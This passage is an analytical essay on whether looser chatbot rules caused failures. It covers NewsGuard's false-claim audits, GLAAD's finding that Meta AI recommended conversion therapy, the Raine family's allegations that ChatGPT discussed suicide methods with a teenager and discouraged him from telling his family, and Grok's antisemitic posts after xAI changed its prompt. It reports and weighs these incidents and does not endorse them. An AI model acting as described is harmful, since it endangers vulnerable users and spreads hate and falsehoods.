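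Averages from so few months are rough, especially because the editions were not equally difficult. NewsGuard applied one method throughout but chose about ten new claims for each edition, so a few unusually convincing stories can move the result by many points. The May 2025 edition concentrated on claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes June's high rate of false information to a surge of breaking news, including the Israel-Iran war, and NewsGuard thinks July's results were better because there was less breaking news. The number of chatbots also varied between ten and eleven, although the August editions used the same ten products.

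NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28%, lower than in August 2025 and slightly lower than in the first edition. Repeating a fixed set of claims every month would have separated changes in the chatbots from changes in the news, but the chatbots could then have found NewsGuard's own fact-checks online.

NewsGuard attributes the rise to chatbots that began searching the web as they stopped declining questions, and then relied on poor sources. There is good evidence that chatbots do rely on such sources. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* describes a test in which NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether a Moldovan politician had compared his people to a flock of sheep. He hadn't, but six of them repeated the invented story, which came from the Pravda network. After Microsoft's Copilot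 stopped citing Pravda's websites, it began citing the network's social media posts.

Results for individual chatbots fit the explanation less well. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 47% a year later, the most striking decline NewsGuard reported. Because it hadn't refused to address any of the claims in 2024, looser refusals can't have caused its decline. It had also been built around web search from the start. Claude's rate of repeating false claims stayed at 10% and Mistral's at 37%. Euronews (2025) reports that when the newspaper Les Echos found similar problems with Mistral's assistant, Mistral said they affected versions with and without web search.

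The scores for individual chatbots are too imprecise to settle the question. The first edition had 300 replies from ten chatbots, or 30 each, and the August 2025 percentages are consistent with the same number. Gemini's rise from 7% to 17% would then be from two false replies to five. NewsGuard could test its explanation by asking the same chatbot the same questions with web search on and off.

A later test suggests that web search doesn't have to lead to such poor results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot pointed out the mistake. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories. They failed to challenge a falsehood less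 often than ordinary search engines did. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the relevant links on its first page of results contained only false information.

The summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than the chatbots, even though both draw on the web. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, so performance depends heavily on how a product judges its sources. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. NPR's questions differed from those in NewsGuard's regular editions, so its result can't be combined with theirs as evidence of improvement.

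## Incidents and lawsuits blamed on looser rules

Critics of the looser rules often cite particular failures instead of test scores. Three failures from 2025 involve Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each company had changed its rules or instructions days or months earlier, and someone blamed the change for what its assistant did. The link is strongest for xAI, whose assistant failed within days of a change to its system prompt. Meta and OpenAI changed how they trained their models, or how they intended to train them, so it is much harder to know what their assistants would have done without the changes.

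### Llama 4 and conversion therapy

GLAAD tested Llama 4 in April 2025 because Meta had announced that the model would present both sides of contentious issues. In *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Jenni Olson, who runs GLAAD's social media safety work, about the test. The testers asked Llama 4 for help with "unwanted same-sex attraction". Promoters of conversion therapy, which claims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, use that phrase, but someone who is simply struggling might use it too.

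Olson said the first reply was good. It called conversion therapy harmful, reassured the user that it was OK to be LGBT and recommended organisations such as the Trevor Project. The second and third replies also offered a "more specific approach" that some people had found helpful, and pointed to an "ex-gay" organisation. The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* quotes a reply that GLAAD posted at the time, in which Meta AI wrote that "some individuals explore: Conversion therapy". The reply also named several providers, but called the practice controversial.

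That caveat is misleading because "controversial" suggests that experts disagree, when all the major medical and psychiatric bodies condemn the practice. A model trained to present two sides of every dispute might well write such a sentence, but a model without that training could make the same mistake. If "unwanted same-sex attraction" appears mostly on websites that promote conversion therapy, a model trained on internet text would connect the phrase with the therapy. GLAAD's own *Build for Everyone* (2026) lists biased or incomplete training data as a cause of false and stereotyped answers about LGBTQ people.

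Testing Llama 3.3 with the same request would help separate these explanations, but neither Olson nor the press coverage mentions a test of any earlier model. Suppose a researcher sent the request 200 times each to Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. If both recommended conversion therapy about 40 times, Meta's new approach would not be to blame. If Llama 3.3 recommended it twice and Llama 4 40 times, the cause would probably be something Meta changed, though it could be the training data rather than the instruction to show both sides.

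The Advocate reports that the replies came from Meta AI, but Olson attributes them to the Llama 4 model. If The Advocate is right, such a test would not fully reproduce what GLAAD saw, because Meta AI has its own system prompt. GLAAD's published account also omits how many times the testers tried. Axios reported only that references to the practice turned up "in some queries".

Olson also sees a political cause. In January 2025 Meta changed its community guidelines to allow users to call LGBT people mentally ill, and she fears that the company has built the same outlook into its AI. But those guidelines govern what people post on Facebook and Instagram, and she offers no evidence that Meta used them in training. She also points out that Meta has a policy against promoting conversion therapy, which makes the replies look more like a failure than a choice. Neither Axios nor The Advocate quotes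 a response from Meta to the finding, and in July 2026 Olson didn't know whether Meta had fixed the problem.

Even if Meta's new approach did cause these replies, the harm came from bad advice rather than from a failure to refuse. Someone who asks for help with unwanted feelings should get an answer, and Meta AI's first reply was a good one.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT since September 2024, at first for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

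The family's original complaint focused on the launch of GPT-4o. They alleged that Altman moved up the release to compete with Google and left no time for proper safety testing (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They want OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over children's accounts and automatically end conversations when someone brings up methods of suicide or self-harm.

The parents added the claim about looser rules later, in their *First Amended Complaint* of 22 October. They allege that OpenAI weakened its self-harm rules twice to keep users engaged. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of their case, describes this as a change in their legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The rules they cite are public, so readers can compare the allegations with OpenAI's wording.

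| Rules | What the parents allege | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm | Refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dropped the refusal and put keeping the user engaged first | Never encourage or enable self-harm; let people feel heard, direct them to support and don't change or quit the conversation |
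| February 2025 | OpenAI removed self-harm from its disallowed content and merely urged caution | Never encourage or enable self-harm; be supportive, offer crisis resources and never change or quit the conversation |

The parents read the 2022 rule more broadly than its wording requires, since a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless isn't asking for content that promotes self-harm. Still, OpenAI's suggested refusal was "I can't answer that", and people who write training examples could easily have applied it to anyone who mentioned suicide. The move to a supportive conversation in 2024 may therefore have been a real change. It is harder to judge whether the change was bad, because a flat refusal can leave a distressed person without help, but a long conversation gives the model more chances to say something dangerous.

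The same 2022 list required ChatGPT to refuse content meant to influence the political process. OpenAI had dropped that broad ban by May 2024, when the first Model Spec let the assistant argue any side of a debate. If looser political rules made ChatGPT worse at handling self-harm, the effect could have begun well before February 2025.

The allegation about February 2025 is the weakest of the three. OpenAI moved the self-harm ban to another heading but kept its wording and Platform-level authority. *News Alert* wrongly claims that OpenAI downgraded the ban to an instruction to take care. The new heading, "Take extra care in risky situations", also covers the ban on helping with crime, which is clearly not just advice. The parents acknowledge in their complaint that the self-harm ban survived, but allege that OpenAI knew it didn't work.

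Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, made a better argument to TIME. He said it was contradictory to tell a model to keep a conversation going and also not to enable self-harm. On paper, OpenAI's rules resolve this conflict. In February, the company gave its guidance on supportive conversations only user-level authority, so the ban on enabling self-harm takes precedence. OpenAI's approved refusal to describe suicide methods also follows both instructions, since it ends with an offer to keep talking.

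But a model is trained on examples and rewards, and may not learn which rules take precedence. If training mostly rewards it for staying warm and present, it could become worse at recognising when to stop. February's wording went slightly further in this direction by saying the assistant should "never" leave such a conversation, where the 2024 draft only told it not to.

The parents allege that ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with their son by January 2025, so the February revision can't explain how those discussions began. They also allege that his use then rose sharply.

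| Month in 2025 | Chats per day | Share with self-harm language |
|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% |
| March | 200 | 11% |
| April | 300 | 17% |

These figures from *News Alert* are consistent with the parents' theory, but they would also be consistent with the boy's condition getting worse and him using ChatGPT more as it did. It is also unclear which rules GPT-4o had learned. OpenAI published the first Model Spec only five days before launching the model, and acknowledged both then and in February that its models did not yet match the document. OpenAI's training records might settle this, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider could see them.

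The parents also offer a different explanation, that ChatGPT's safeguards fail in long conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. In a passage the parents quote, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then break its own rules many messages later.

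The parents also cite test results from the GPT-5 system card to argue that OpenAI's original testing hid the danger. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but 73.5% when it tested whole dialogues. The parents may be right about the testing, but the same figures weaken the claim about rules, because the gap is between two tests of GPT-4o, not two sets of rules. The longer tests may also have used harder requests, which would explain part of the drop.

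When the amended complaint appeared, OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics and said it continuously refines its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*. In its August post, OpenAI had defended its existing safeguards, saying that it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help and that the product suggests breaks during very long sessions. It has since introduced parental controls and separate rules for teenagers. These additions suggest OpenAI saw room for improvement, but they don't show that its earlier rules caused a death.

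The parents have asked for a jury trial. The encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* described the case as ongoing in March 2026, and the parents' account of what ChatGPT did and why remains an allegation.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok replies publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network, to users who address it. In July 2025, its account posted antisemitic comments and praise for Adolf Hitler, days after xAI had instructed it to give less weight to political correctness.

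| Date in July 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that his team has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| Holiday weekend, 4–6 July | xAI adds a line to Grok's public system prompt telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | xAI updates the code behind the account and, by its own account, accidentally brings back old instructions |
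| 8 July | Grok's antisemitic posts peak; that evening xAI pauses its replies and deletes the line about political incorrectness |
| 9 July | Musk writes that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" |

In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) connects the posts to the line xAI added over the weekend. eWeek also reports that the offensive posts seem to have started only after xAI changed the prompt.

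xAI's own explanation is slightly different. It apologised and blamed the code update of 7 July. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch page that reproduces the company's statement, gives the duration as 16 hours, which would mean that the old instructions stayed in force until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the language model itself.

According to ITC.ua (2025), Grok's old instructions were to speak plainly without fear of offending politically correct people, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human being. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that these instructions led Grok to mirror posts even when they were extremist. On this account, the looser attitude to giving offence was only partly to blame, because a bot that copies the tone of a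 hateful thread will write something hateful whatever its instructions on political correctness.

Even so, this sequence is stronger evidence of causation than either of the other cases. A system prompt affects the next reply, whereas a change to the Model Spec affects replies only through training. xAI also published the line it had added, so outsiders could compare it with the posts, and the behavior it called for resembled the failure. xAI accepted that its instructions were to blame. The admission was embarrassing, which makes it more credible, but blaming the instructions also protected the reputation of xAI's models days after it launched Grok 4.

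It is hard to single out the returning instructions as the cause because so much else changed in the same few days. eWeek counts several updates to the prompt between Sunday and Tuesday, any of which could have contributed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the problem "came to a head" on 8 July, which suggests that it began earlier. If some of the offensive posts came before 11 p.m. on 7 July, the returning instructions can't explain them, and the line from the weekend becomes a more likely cause.

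The model may have changed too. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested that xAI had quietly started using Grok 4 on X before its official launch. She thought a real fix would probably require retraining. Her explanation contradicts xAI's account, and she presented it as likely rather than confirmed.

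Musk puts more of the blame on users who set out to provoke Grok. If he is right, this was partly harmful compliance, because people asked for hateful posts and Grok wrote them. But Engadget also reports that Grok made Nazi references in replies to people who hadn't asked for anything like that, which compliance doesn't explain.

The end of the episode doesn't show which change mattered either. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness, but it also paused Grok's replies and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts. The posts would therefore have stopped even if the line had been harmless.

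MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the line later appeared in Grok 4's published instructions, and BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI then removed it. This could have been a useful second test of the line's effect, but xAI found that Grok 4 was also matching its answers to opinions Musk might hold, which could also explain any offensive answers from that period.

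Grok's scores on contested topics also suggest that permissiveness alone wasn't enough to cause the July incident. Grok 3 was already the most permissive model in SpeechMap's tests in April, but a model can write almost any political argument on request without volunteering praise for Hitler. Most likely, xAI's instructions caused much of the trouble, but the line about political incorrectness wasn't enough by itself. The other cause was most plausibly the instruction to match the tone of other people's posts.

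### What single cases can establish

One well-documented case proves that a failure is possible and can suggest how it happens, which researchers can then test. After the Grok incident, for example, developers would be wise to test a new system prompt on hostile threads before releasing it. The Raine complaint is a good reason to test self-harm safeguards over hundreds of messages instead of one.

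Incidents and lawsuits can't show how often a model fails, because nobody knows how many similar conversations went well. They are also a poor guide to trends, because their number can grow with use even if the model is no more dangerous than before. A chatbot that gives one seriously harmful reply in every ten million conversations would give ten a week at 100 million weekly conversations and thirty a week at 300 million.

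Publicity also distorts how common these incidents appear. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) repeated the Llama 4 finding more than a year after the original tests, as one of the harms in GLAAD's new report, so a count of headlines would include it twice. Harms from overly strict refusals rarely make the news. If a stricter assistant turns away a frightened teenager with a one-line refusal and he never tells anyone, reporters have no transcript to quote and there is probably no lawsuit.
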